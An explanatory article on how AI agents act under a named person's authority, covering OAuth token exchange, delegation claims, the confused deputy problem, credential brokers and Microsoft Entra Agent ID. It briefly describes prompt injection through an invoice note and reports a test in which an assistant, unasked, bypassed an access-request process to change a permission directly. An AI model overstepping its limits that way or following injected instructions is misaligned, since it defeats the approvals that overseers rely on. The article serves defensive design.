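# On-behalf-of delegation for AI agents: acting under a named person's authority

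## What it means for an agent to act on someone's behalf

In on-behalf-of delegation, an AI agent uses some of a particular person's rights while keeping its own identity, so that every service it calls can identify both the agent and the person. AI agents are programs built on language models that take actions, such as reading mail, changing records or paying bills, and choose many of their steps as they go. Each action requires access to a protected system, so the agent needs authority to act. It may use its own credentials, impersonate a user, or act openly on a user's behalf. The choice affects how much data a mistake can expose and whether anyone can later work out who asked for what.

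Most of the vocabulary for delegating to AI agents comes from OAuth, an older family of internet standards that let one program use another on a person's behalf, and people who write standards have so far preferred to reuse it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other firms, explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes OAuth, has since adopted the draft. The handling of "on behalf of" delegation remains unsettled, however, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it among its questions for public comment.

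### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. For example, a bank can verify a customer's identity and still refuse to let her withdraw money from her neighbour's account.

When an agent acts for a person, both the agent and the person need to be authenticated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates confirming that the agent software is the program it claims to be from confirming who the person is and capturing her intent to delegate specific permissions. Verifying that an agent is a company's genuine assistant does not show that anyone asked it to act. The authorization question is then whether this agent may perform this action, for this person, at this time.

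### OAuth, by way of a calendar

Someone who wants a scheduling app to read her calendar could give the app her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than it needs, and she can't limit what it can access or for how long. She can revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other app she gave it to. A break-in at any of those apps exposes the password and everything it protects.

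OAuth instead gives the app a separate credential and defines four roles. The person is the user ("resource owner" in Hardt's text), and the scheduling app is the client. The resource server holds the calendar, and the authorization server checks identities, obtains the user's approval and issues credentials. One company may run both servers, and one authorization server may issue credentials for many resource servers.

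The app sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a request to read her calendar. She logs in there, so the app never receives her password, and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the app with a code that represents her approval. The app exchanges that code, along with proof of its own identity, for an access token. It sends the token to the resource server, which checks it and returns the calendar entries.

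An access token is a string that represents permission for a certain kind of access for a limited time. A scope, such as "calendar.read", names the kind of access, and each service defines its own scopes. Some tokens are references that the resource server uses to look up the permission. Others contain the details of the permission and a signature that lets the resource server detect tampering. A common format for these self-contained tokens is the JSON Web Token (JWT), whose named fields are called claims. Separate claims identify the user, the issuer, the service the token is meant for, and the time it expires.

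An agent fits this scheme as a client, and South treats it as one, but the fit is imperfect. Clicking "Approve" expresses a fairly definite wish, whereas a user who forwards a long email thread to an agent and tells it to deal with the matter leaves the agent to work out how much she meant to authorize.

### Delegation, impersonation and standing credentials

Suppose Alice, an accounts clerk, asks an AI assistant to email reminders for 12 overdue invoices. She is allowed to read 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices in the company's database. The assistant looks up the 12 and has a second agent draft the emails. In OAuth terms, Alice is the user, the assistant is the client, the invoice database and the mail system are resource servers, and the company's login service is the authorization server. Alice is also the human principal, the named person for whom an agent acts. A principal is any person,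 organisation or program that a system can identify and give rights to.

The company could give the assistant a standing credential, which is a long-lived secret or permission that works whether or not anyone has asked for anything. Examples include an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts as proof, and a service account, a login that belongs to a program. OAuth supports this arrangement, since Hardt allows a client to obtain tokens with its own credentials when it acts on its own behalf or under a permission arranged in advance. The tokens may be short-lived, but the client can use the same secret to get new ones at any time. If the assistant serves every clerk in the company through one such account, the account will probably need access to all 10,000 invoices.

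An agent can use a person's rights through impersonation or delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides the definitions in general use. In its example, program A has to call service C for user B. Under impersonation, A receives all of B's rights within some defined context, where C cannot distinguish it from B. Other parts of the identity system may record that A is acting, but the definition doesn't require this. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and is identified to C as B's representative, acting with some of B's rights.

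The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation by what the service receiving the request can see, not by how much authority each grants. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can have a narrow scope, a short life, or even be limited to a single use, and nothing in their definition of delegation stops a user from delegating nearly everything.

In a JWT this can come down to one claim. Here are the contents of a token with which the assistant might read invoices for Alice, again invented:

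```
{
  "iss":   "company-login-service",
  "aud":   "invoice-database",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp":   1791367500,
  "act":   { "sub": "billing-assistant" }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, and "aud" (for "audience") identifies the service that should accept the token. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The subject, "sub", is Alice, and the actor, "act", is the assistant. The assistant would get such a token by sending the authorization server a token exchange request. Without the "act" claim, this would be an impersonation token, and the database would receive no indication that the assistant exists.

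| | Standing credential | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity the database sees | The assistant | Alice | Alice and the assistant |
| Invoices within reach | Up to 10,000 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Invoices within reach that the task does not need | Up to 9,988 | Up to 1,988 | Up to 1,988 |

Access is limited to 2,000 invoices only if the database also checks which invoices Alice herself may read, because the scope "invoices.read" does not list specific invoices. If the database checked only the scope, a valid token would give access to all 10,000. Delegation alone does not reduce access to 12 invoices either; someone has to write a narrower grant.

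Vendors apply "on behalf of" to both impersonation and delegation, so the phrase is a poor guide to which one a product uses. The agent's identity can also appear in different parts of a token, since South accepts either the "act" claim or the "azp" claim as the field that identifies it. The surest check is to decode a token the system has issued and see whether the agent appears in it. Often it will not, because by South's account agents commonly impersonate their users today, most plainly when they operate a web browser as a person would, and services then log the agent's actions as the user's own.

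### The confused deputy

Even when a system identifies everyone correctly, a program can use the wrong authority for the job. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, "a nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about the use of language features in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there.

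The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had a good reason to have write access to that file, but the user had no right to write to it. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them all inadequate. The compiler cannot reject every file outside the user's directory, because people have legitimate reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot reject every file in SYSX, because someone with proper access to that directory may want output there. Checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to revise the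 compiler whenever somebody added another sensitive file.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence to write in the SYSX directory, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a given write. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

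A confused deputy is a program that has been led to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) links this problem to ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares ambient authority to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. On Unix, for example, a program requests a file by name without presenting a particular credential. If a program cannot tell which authority it is using, it cannot reserve that authority for one purpose.

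Hardy's remedy, which Miller and colleagues share, is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her output file instead of a file name. She has no capability for the billing file, so she could not direct the output there.

An access token solves part of the problem, because the assistant has to present a particular token and so its authority is no longer entirely ambient. But the token above grants permission to read invoices in general, and the invoice number arrives separately, perhaps from somebody else. Miller and colleagues also warn that separate keys protect a program only if it uses each key for its intended purpose, and that a program that tries every key until one works is open to the same confusion. An assistant that holds Alice's token and a service account, and uses the account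 whenever the database rejects the token, would be doing this.

If the assistant has only the service account, Alice could ask, by mistake or on purpose, about an invoice outside the 2,000 she is allowed to see. The database would check the assistant's permission, which covers the invoice, and return it. The same thing happened with Hardy's compiler. If the assistant used the delegated token instead, a database that checks Alice's own rights would refuse.

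Unlike Hardy's compiler, which followed steps that its programmers had fixed, an agent chooses its own steps. As Booth and colleagues describe, it also keeps fetching material as it works, so nobody can list in advance when it will use its authority. Some of that material may come from strangers. A customer's note on an invoice, for example, can hide instructions that the assistant follows as if Alice had given them, an attack known as prompt injection. Under Alice's delegated token, such a note could still lead the assistant to any of the 1,988 invoices that she is allowed to read but that the reminders do not need.

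## Choosing whose authority the agent should use

The assistant could send Alice's 12 reminders under any of four identities. It could log in to the invoice database with a service account or API key that it shares with other programs, pose as Alice, act for her under its own name, or use an account that the company gives to it alone. The emails would read the same in every case, but the choice starts to matter when something goes wrong or Alice resigns.

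### Four arrangements compared

| | Identity the database receives | Name in the log | What a thief or a misled agent can reach | When Alice leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account or API key | The shared account | The shared account | Up to 10,000 invoices | Nothing changes |
| Impersonation | Alice | Alice | Up to 2,000 invoices, and anything else the borrowed login opens | Depends on which credential the agent borrowed |
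| Delegation | Alice and the assistant | Both, if the database records both | What the grant covers, up to 2,000 invoices | New tokens stop once the company disables her account |
| The agent's own account | The assistant | The assistant | Whatever the company gave the account | Nothing changes, but the agent may need a new owner |

With a shared account, the database can't distinguish the assistant from a nightly backup script that uses the same key. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) notes that if such an agent starts requesting data it shouldn't have, the company has no separate identity to restrict or cut off. It can disable the account, but that also stops every other program that depends on it. The account keeps working after Alice leaves, which is a problem if she kept a copy of the key. The security company SpyCloud says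 in ExecutiveBiz's *SpyCloud* that an exposed service account can stay usable for months because offboarding, forced credential changes and multifactor prompts don't apply to it.

Impersonation cuts the agent's reach to 2,000 invoices but records everything it does under Alice's name. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that Nudge Security, which monitors AI tools at its customers, found that agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them. When Alice leaves the company, an agent that drives her browser should stop once the company ends her sessions and disables her login, but an API key she created in an outside service may keep working until somebody finds and revokes it. Nudge also warns that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles, so if Alice moved to marketing,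 her agent could go on reading invoices.

Delegation gives the database both the person's name and the agent's, and a stolen token gives access only to what the grant covers, until the token expires. An attacker who breaks into the assistant's own systems gets more, because an agent that serves 300 clerks may hold tokens for all of them. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, according to Help Net Security, attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift's AI chat tool access to its customers' systems and used them to take Salesforce data belonging to hundreds of companies. When Alice leaves, the authorization server should refuse to issue new tokens for her. Existing ones may work until they expire, and any unfinished task stops until a colleague requests it under the colleague's own rights.

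The fourth arrangement can look a lot like hiring someone. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the documentation for a product still in preview, describes how an agent can have a user account with a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisation chart. Colleagues can mention the agent in a chat as they would a person, and the company pays for a licence. The account has no password, and it disappears when the company deletes the agent.

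An attacker can still steal a secret and use it to act as the agent. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber staged an incident with a script that starts from a secret belonging to the agent's blueprint, the template from which Microsoft's system creates agents. The script exchanges the secret for tokens in three steps and posts a chat message as the agent. The chat log entry contained an account name and number but nothing that identified the sender as an agent. Graeber had to trace a token identifier to the sign-in log to find fields that did. He had named the account "MrRoboto4", but with a more ordinary name it would have passed for an employee's account. None of the records he assembled identifies a person who asked for the message.

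### Effective authority as an intersection

An agent that acts for someone should be able to do only what four separate limits all permit:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ grant ∩ current policy

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, meaning the actions that appear in every set it joins. The user's rights are whatever Alice could do herself. The agent's ceiling is the most the company lets this agent do for anyone. The grant is what Alice delegated for this task. Current policy covers conditions that can change by the hour, such as a freeze on contact with a customer.

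Ibrahim and Li (2026), two Huawei researchers, propose much the same rule in *Overlaying Governance*. They require every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the delegated authority it holds at the time of the request. They add these checks to a company's existing access rules without changing those rules.

Suppose the assistant's ceiling lets it read any invoice and send mail, but never change an amount. Current policy allows both.

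| Limits in force | Invoices the assistant can read |
|---|---|
| Ceiling and policy only, as with a shared service account | 10,000 |
| The same, plus Alice's rights | 2,000 |
| The same, plus a grant for the 12 reminders | 12 |

If Alice mistypes a number and the grant includes another clerk's invoice, that invoice is excluded because it is not among her 2,000. If the company opens a dispute with one of the 12 customers an hour later and freezes that account, the total falls to 11, even though nobody has changed the grant. Alice can correct the amount on an invoice, but the assistant can't, because its ceiling doesn't allow it.

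Microsoft builds part of such a ceiling into Entra, its identity service. Companies can't make an agent a Global Administrator, and even an administrator can't consent to give one full control of all user accounts. Delegated permissions also can't exceed the user's own access, so an agent with delegated access to one person's calendar can manage only that calendar. But Microsoft does let agents hold the Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator roles, which cover a company's whole mail and document systems. A billing assistant needs a far lower ceiling, which the company has to set itself.

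Under impersonation, the database can't apply the ceiling because it can't detect that an agent is calling. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, shows why this matters. His team was testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to and there was no attack. In the design Vuppala recommends, the application identifies the caller as the assistant and refuses the change, however valid the user's login. If the assistant had used a shared administrator account, the application would have had no way to distinguish it from an administrator.

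### The case against delegation

An agent limited to Alice's rights can do no more than she can, but those rights are often broader than she needs. She may be able to read some of her 2,000 invoices only because she once covered for a colleague and nobody removed the access afterwards. In a survey by the security company Delinea, IT leaders reported limiting agents to the existing permissions of the people they act for. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) notes that those permissions may include privileges accumulated over years. Old access does more harm when an agent has it, because Alice has little reason and no time to open the extra invoices, while an agent that searches everything it can access will find them.

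Excess access seems to be common. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary. A narrow grant or a low ceiling would remove most of the excess. Where a company has neither, delegation can be the worse choice, because giving the assistant its own account with access to 300 overdue invoices would expose less than giving it Alice's full rights.

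Alice's permissions can also be too narrow for the task. Before the assistant sends a reminder, it may need to know whether another department has a dispute with the customer, but Alice can't see other departments' files. A separate service can answer that one question, yes or no, under the company's own authority, without showing the assistant the files. This is safer than widening Alice's access or giving the assistant a second, more powerful login.

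### Overnight, shared and scheduled work

Suppose Alice asks the agent at six in the evening to send the reminders overnight, an hour apart, and then goes home. Her first access token may expire long before the last email, and she won't be there to log in again. South warns that long tasks can outlive their initial tokens, and that agents then need a way to renew them without gaining more access than the work requires. Delegation is still the right description, because Alice asked for the reminders. The grant has to last until morning, and the authorization server should check her account each time it renews a token, so that if the company dismisses her at nine that evening, the remaining emails don't go out in her name.

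Whether a particular person asked for the work is a better test of whose authority to use than whether she is at her desk. Microsoft's guidance recommends the agent's own identity for scheduled tasks and for background processing without user interaction, and the on-behalf-of flow for work that needs a user's permissions and context. The overnight reminders fit both descriptions, so the guidance could lead a reader to choose the agent's own identity for them. If the assistant switched to its own identity when Alice went home, it would have access to whatever its own account could reach instead of her 2,000 invoices.

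This does leave a grant in force while nobody is watching, which has some of the drawbacks of a standing credential. Companies are not good at ending such access. Help Net Security reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders in Delinea's survey said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

An agent in a team channel may serve several people with different access rights. Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla share a channel. Alice can read 2,000 invoices and Ben 1,500, with 600 in common. Carla, a contractor, can read only 50, all of which Alice and Ben can also read. If the agent uses everyone's combined rights, Carla can ask it about any of 2,900 invoices, and it becomes a confused deputy. If it uses only the rights that all three share, it leaks nothing but can read only 50 invoices, which makes it nearly useless to Alice. If it uses the rights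 of whoever asks, it might fetch an invoice for Alice and post the answer where Carla can read it.

Fetching and posting need separate checks. A workable rule is to fetch using the asker's access rights, post to the channel only what every member may see, and send the rest to the asker privately. The assistant also has to keep what it fetched for Alice out of its later answers to Ben, which is difficult if the whole channel shares one conversation history. Builders have to enforce these rules themselves, because South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared by a group. A company that doesn't want to build this can give the channel's agent its own account, with access only to what every member may read.

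The third case is a job that no individual asked for. Company policy requires a list of every overdue invoice at the end of each month. Under Alice's rights, the list would cover only her 2,000 invoices. If the finance director delegated the job, the list would be complete, but the job would stop running when she left. Until then, the log would show her as the person behind a 2 a.m. run she may not have known about.

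That work belongs to the company, so the agent should do it under its own identity, with permissions written for the job. Those permissions might let it read the amount, due date and status of all 10,000 invoices and write one report, but not send mail. In the intersection, the company's permission for the job replaces Alice's rights. Microsoft advises companies to use such permissions sparingly. In its example, an agent that draws organisation charts may need to read every employee's profile, but Entra would reject a request for permission to edit them all.

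Ibrahim and Li seem to rule out letting an agent act under its own account, since they require that agents function only with a user's delegation. A good reason for this requirement is that an agent's own account can stay active after everyone who cared about it has left. But the company can deal with this by naming an employee who answers for the job, without having to record her as having asked for each run.

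South describes agents that alternate between acting independently and acting for a user. Such an agent needs to choose one authority for each task before starting it, or it can run into the same problem as Hardy's compiler.

### When a service accepts only an API key

Some services accept only an API key. Suppose the invoice database is one of them, with a single key that opens all 10,000 invoices. The company can still use delegation for every step except the last if it puts a credential broker between the agent and the database. A broker is a separate service that holds the key and makes the calls, so the agent never has the key.

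When the assistant needs an invoice, it sends the broker its delegated token and the invoice number. The broker verifies the token, then checks that Alice may read this invoice, that the assistant may read invoices at all, that the grant covers this one, and that policy allows it today. It records both names and the request, calls the database with the key, and returns the result. The database can't help with these checks because it identifies callers only by the key. Another system must therefore supply the broker with a list of who may read what, and the broker will make wrong decisions whenever that list is out of date.

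An agent can't reveal a credential it doesn't hold, even if someone manipulates its prompts. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which covers the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that 81% of respondents agreed that prompt manipulation could cause an agent to reveal credentials or tokens. In Biometric Update, Vuppala describes a similar arrangement for changes to people's access, in which a provisioning service holds the powerful credential and takes the details of each change from the approved request, never from the agent.

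The database's log will show the same key on every line. To find out who read a particular invoice, an investigator has to consult the broker's records, and if those are missing or altered, the database can't supply the names. If the database has a field for a request number, the broker should fill it in so that an investigator can match the two logs. The broker also becomes an attractive target, since anyone who takes it over can read all 10,000 invoices.

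Attribution also fails if anyone else has a copy of the key. ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, a Japanese article on a survey by the API company Postman, reports that 22.1% of organisations leave agents' credentials in environment variables or ".env" files, which are ordinary program settings and easy to copy. A company that installs a broker should replace the old key at the same time, or a forgotten script can keep using it to call the database directly.

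Some companies will already have something like a broker without having planned one. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, an agent logs in to a tool server, which may then have to log in to another service, such as Salesforce or GitHub. In October 2025 South found that MCP had not fully standardised this second login, which often relied on custom code. If that code uses one key for everybody and keeps no record of who asked, the company is back to using a shared service account. Commercial products also exist. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, credits Postman's product, Passport, with ending the company's sprawl of API keys and governing its agents' access, though this is the vendor's account of its own product.

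### How deployed agents authenticate

Several surveys from 2026 asked companies what their agents use to log in, and all were sponsored by companies with something to sell. Aembit, an access-management company, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) come from companies that sell tools for managing agents. Postman's survey has by far the largest sample.

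| Survey | Sample and date | Sponsor | What agents use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security on the Cloud Security Alliance survey | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit | 52% a workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity, 31% a person's identity, 12% unsure |
| Okta | 306 security executives in six countries, June 2026 | Okta | 21% shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions |
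| ITmedia on the Postman survey | 8,953 developers, architects and executives worldwide, 2026 | Postman | 30.1% the same credentials as ordinary API clients; 39.7% have not addressed the question |
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, October 2026 | Gravitee | 17% give each agent its own identity |

The Cloud Security Alliance's percentages add up to far more than 100 because many organisations use several arrangements at once. Another of its surveys, conducted with the identity company Strata, found that 44% of respondents were using or planning to use static API keys for agents. Because that figure includes plans, it doesn't show how many companies have deployed them.

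Shared credentials are common, though estimates range from 21% to 43%. Estimates for agents with their own identities range from 17% to 36%, and some of that spread may come from the surveys' wording. A company that gives one agent in ten its own identity could count towards the 36% but not towards Gravitee's 17%. Wording can't explain all of it, because Help Net Security reports that about a third of the companies in Postman's survey have given every agent its own identity. The surveys differ even more on how quickly companies can cut off a rogue agent. Gravitee found that 6% could do it within an hour, while Okta found that 26% could do it within minutes. Sponsorship alone can't account for that gap, because both companies sell remedies.

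Better-organised companies do not necessarily share fewer credentials. In Postman's survey, 43.2% of the companies that design their APIs before the surrounding software let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of those that never design them first, according to Help Net Security. The first group also runs more agents, which may explain the difference, but the survey shows only a correlation. The 43.2% figure may also be wrong, because ITmedia gives the same number as the share of those companies with agents in production, and one of the two reports may have copied the wrong number.

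None of these figures separately measures delegation in which both identities are visible. The 52% with a workload identity could include some, because a workload identity establishes which process is running, and that process can also carry a delegated grant (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). A better clue may be that 68% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, which would be surprising if most of them were recording both identities.

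## How an agent obtains a delegated token

A service can record both Alice and the assistant only if the credential it receives identifies them both. The invoice database accepts only tokens signed by the company's authorization server. To get one, the assistant sends the server a token that represents Alice and another that represents itself, and requests a new token that combines them.

### A token exchange, field by field

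Jones and colleagues define this request in their token exchange standard. Suppose Alice logs in to the company's chat application and asks for the 12 reminders. The chat application passes her token to the assistant, which has already logged in under its own name. The assistant then sends the authorization server a request like this one, simplified for reading:

```
POST /token
Authorization: Basic <the assistant's client ID and secret>

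grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = <Alice's token>
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
actor_token        = <the assistant's token>
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = invoice-database
scope              = invoices.read
```

The "Authorization" line authenticates the assistant as the client, and "grant_type" marks the request as a token exchange. The request also gives the type of both the subject token and the actor token. The server needs these types to read the tokens because the standard also covers an older XML format and tokens from other issuers.

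The last two fields describe the access the assistant wants. A client that knows the service's address but not its name can send the address in a field called "resource" instead of sending an audience. A client may list several services and several scopes, but this requests every scope at every service. If the assistant asked for "invoices.read" and "mail.send" at both the invoice database and the mail system, it would request four permissions but need only two, which it could avoid by making two separate requests.

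Decoded, Alice's token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss":     "company-login-service",
  "aud":     "company-login-service",
  "sub":     "alice",
  "scope":   "invoices.read mail.send",
  "exp":     1791370800,
  "may_act": { "sub": "billing-assistant" }
}
```

The assistant's own token is simpler:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login-service",
  "aud": "company-login-service",
  "sub": "billing-assistant",
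  "exp": 1791370800
}
```

The server must validate both tokens. For a JWT, this normally means checking the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. The server then applies the company's policy on who may act for whom, and where. WSO2's *Token Exchange for AI Agents*, the documentation for an identity server that supports this exchange, describes a further check that the agent is a registered and active identity in the organisation. If the company deactivates the assistant, that check should stop it from getting new delegated tokens even while its own token is still valid.

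If the request passes, the server returns the new token with its type and its lifetime in seconds. It must also state the scope if it granted anything other than what the client requested. If either token is invalid or breaks policy, the server returns the error "invalid_request". If it won't issue tokens for the target service, it should return "invalid_target". Besides its issuer and expiry time, the new token contains:

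```
{
  "aud":   "invoice-database",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act":   { "sub": "billing-assistant" }
}
```

The server took the subject from Alice's token and the actor from the assistant's. The audience is now the invoice database, and the new token omits "mail.send" because the assistant didn't request it.

The exchange doesn't cancel the tokens submitted for it. The assistant still holds Alice's original token and, until that token expires, can use it to request a token for the mail system or for anything else that policy allows. The narrow scope of the new token therefore restricts someone who steals that token more than it restricts the assistant.

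### Permission to act for Alice

The "may_act" claim in Alice's token identifies a party that may act for her. The authorization server can compare it with the subject of the actor token. If a marketing agent not named in the claim sent Alice's token with its own, the server could refuse the request.

The "may_act" claim records a permission, while "act" records that someone is using one. A token with only "may_act" does not show the invoice database that the assistant is calling.

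"may_act" identifies the agent but not the task, and the server has to include it when it issues Alice's token, perhaps before she has decided to use an agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that tightens the rules for the "act" claim, accepts "may_act" as only one possible basis for delegation. The server may rely instead on a grant registered in advance, a record of the user's consent, or a policy rule. The draft also forbids the server to copy "may_act" into the tokens it issues.

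### Leaving out the actor or the client's credentials

The actor token is optional. If the assistant sends only Alice's token, the standard treats the exchange as a request for impersonation, and the new token has Alice as its subject and no "act" claim. Some current servers can still support delegation in this case, because they identify the agent from the credentials it uses to authenticate. Jones and colleagues therefore go too far, as a description of current products, when they call delegation impossible because the request contains no token for a second party.

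Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that identifies both parties, so a server could validate the assistant's token and still return one that identifies only Alice. Under McGuinness's draft, a server that can't issue the delegated token a client asked for must reject the request instead of substituting an ordinary token.

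The standard also lets each company decide whether clients must authenticate, and omitting authentication is more dangerous. Suppose a thief copies Alice's token from a log file. Its audience is the authorization server, so the invoice database should reject it. But if the server exchanges tokens for anyone who asks, the thief can send it as a subject token and request one that works at the invoice database, then another that works at the mail system. Jones and colleagues warn of this danger. When clients have to authenticate, the stolen token alone is not enough, and the server can also check whether the client may act for other people.

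A developer could easily miss the warning, because the standard's appendix gives one example of impersonation and one of delegation, and neither request includes client credentials. An actor token is a poor substitute for those credentials, because a thief who found Alice's token in a log may have found the assistant's there too. WSO2's example request includes an application's ID and secret as well as the agent's token.

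### The exchange in Microsoft Entra

In Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that handles agents, the credentials that authenticate an agent belong to its blueprint. One blueprint can serve many agents of the same type. Suppose the company created the billing assistant from a blueprint for finance agents.

When Alice signs in to the chat application, the application asks Entra for a token whose audience is the blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* calls this token Tc. The application sends Tc to the agent's service, which then makes two requests:

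| Field | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| "client_id" | The blueprint | The assistant |
| "client_assertion" (proof of the client's identity) | The blueprint's credential | T1, the token from the first request |
| "fmi_path" | The assistant | Not used |
| "assertion" | Not used | Tc |
| "scope" | Microsoft's token-exchange service | The access the assistant wants |
| "grant_type" | "client_credentials" | The JWT bearer grant, an older OAuth method |

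The first request exchanges the blueprint's credential for T1, a token that identifies the assistant as one of the blueprint's agents. In the second request, the assistant authenticates with T1 and presents Tc as evidence that Alice signed in. Tc corresponds to the subject token in the standard exchange, while T1 serves as both the actor token and the client's credentials. A request that omits the actor is therefore unauthenticated and should fail.

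Before issuing the final token, Entra checks that Tc's audience is the blueprint. It also uses T1's "azp" claim to check that T1 came from that blueprint, and checks that T1's subject is the agent making the request. T1's audience is Microsoft's token-exchange service, not the blueprint, which could mislead someone debugging the flow.

The check on Tc's audience prevents the agent from reusing a token that Alice obtained for another purpose. If the assistant came across her token for Microsoft Graph (the programming interface to a company's mail, files and directory) and tried to exchange it, Entra would reject it with error AADSTS50013. Under McGuinness's more permissive draft, a server must not reject an access token merely because its audience is a service other than the authorization server, so it has to rely on other checks to prevent such reuse.

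Entra's checks connect Tc to the blueprint, but not to one particular agent. If the company also created a debt-collection agent from the finance blueprint, the documented checks would not prevent that agent from presenting the Tc that Alice obtained for the billing assistant, though the agent's own permissions would still limit what it could do. A thief who stole the blueprint's credential could also use it to obtain a T1 for any of the blueprint's agents. Microsoft advises against using a client secret in production and prefers a managed identity, a credential that its cloud stores and renews automatically.

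### The user and the agent in Entra's tokens

Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, ran this flow in a test organisation and published the decoded tokens. In the final token, the "oid" (object ID), "name" and "idtyp" claims described the user. The "appid" claim and the application's display name identified the agent. The "scp" claim listed the permission the agent had inherited from its blueprint, which was to read directory groups.

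This is delegation as Jones and colleagues define it, since the receiving service can identify both parties. Microsoft's description does use the word "impersonating", but it refers to the blueprint, which poses as the agent to obtain T1. A service written to look for an "act" claim would have to read "appid" instead, or "azp" in the newer version of Entra's tokens.

The same claims can have different meanings in tokens from Entra's other flows. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded one token from each:

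| Flow | "oid" | "appid" | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | The agent | The agent | "roles": read users |
| The agent acts for a person | The person | The agent | "scp": read groups |
| The agent uses its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent | "scp": read groups |

The "idtyp" claim has the value "user" even when an agent uses its own user account and no person is involved, so a database cannot rely on that value to identify a human user. Microsoft's *Agent token claims* lists optional claims, including "xms_act_fct" and "xms_sub_fct", that help a service recognise agents' tokens. A company that needs to distinguish employees from agents with accounts should check for those claims or look up the account.

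### Approval in advance on the blueprint

Alice never sees a consent screen for letting this assistant act for her. Microsoft doesn't allow an individual agent identity to start an interactive sign-in, so a user can't consent to one, and an attempt returns error AADSTS82014. In the Semperis test, the user saw a consent prompt, but it covered the client application's access to the blueprint.

The organisation has to approve the agent's permissions beforehand. Semperis' *Setting agent identity permissions* describes how an administrator grants the blueprint a delegated permission, such as reading groups, and then marks the permission as inheritable. Microsoft explains that this marking has no effect until an administrator also consents on the blueprint principal, the object that represents the blueprint within one organisation. Every agent the organisation has created from the blueprint then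 receives the permission.

This saves a company with 40 similar agents from approving each one, but it also gives all 40 a permission that perhaps only one needs. If only the billing assistant should read invoices, the company can grant that permission directly to the assistant or give it a separate blueprint. Consent can also cover a single user. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas recorded it for one user with a separate command, which they could have skipped if they had already consented on behalf of everyone. A company could therefore approve the assistant for Alice but not for Ben, though neither would see a prompt naming the assistant.

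Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists four places where permissions or related settings can appear: the blueprint's list of required access, its inheritable permissions, the blueprint principal, and the agent identity itself. A reviewer who checks only the assistant's agent identity could miss any permissions it inherits.

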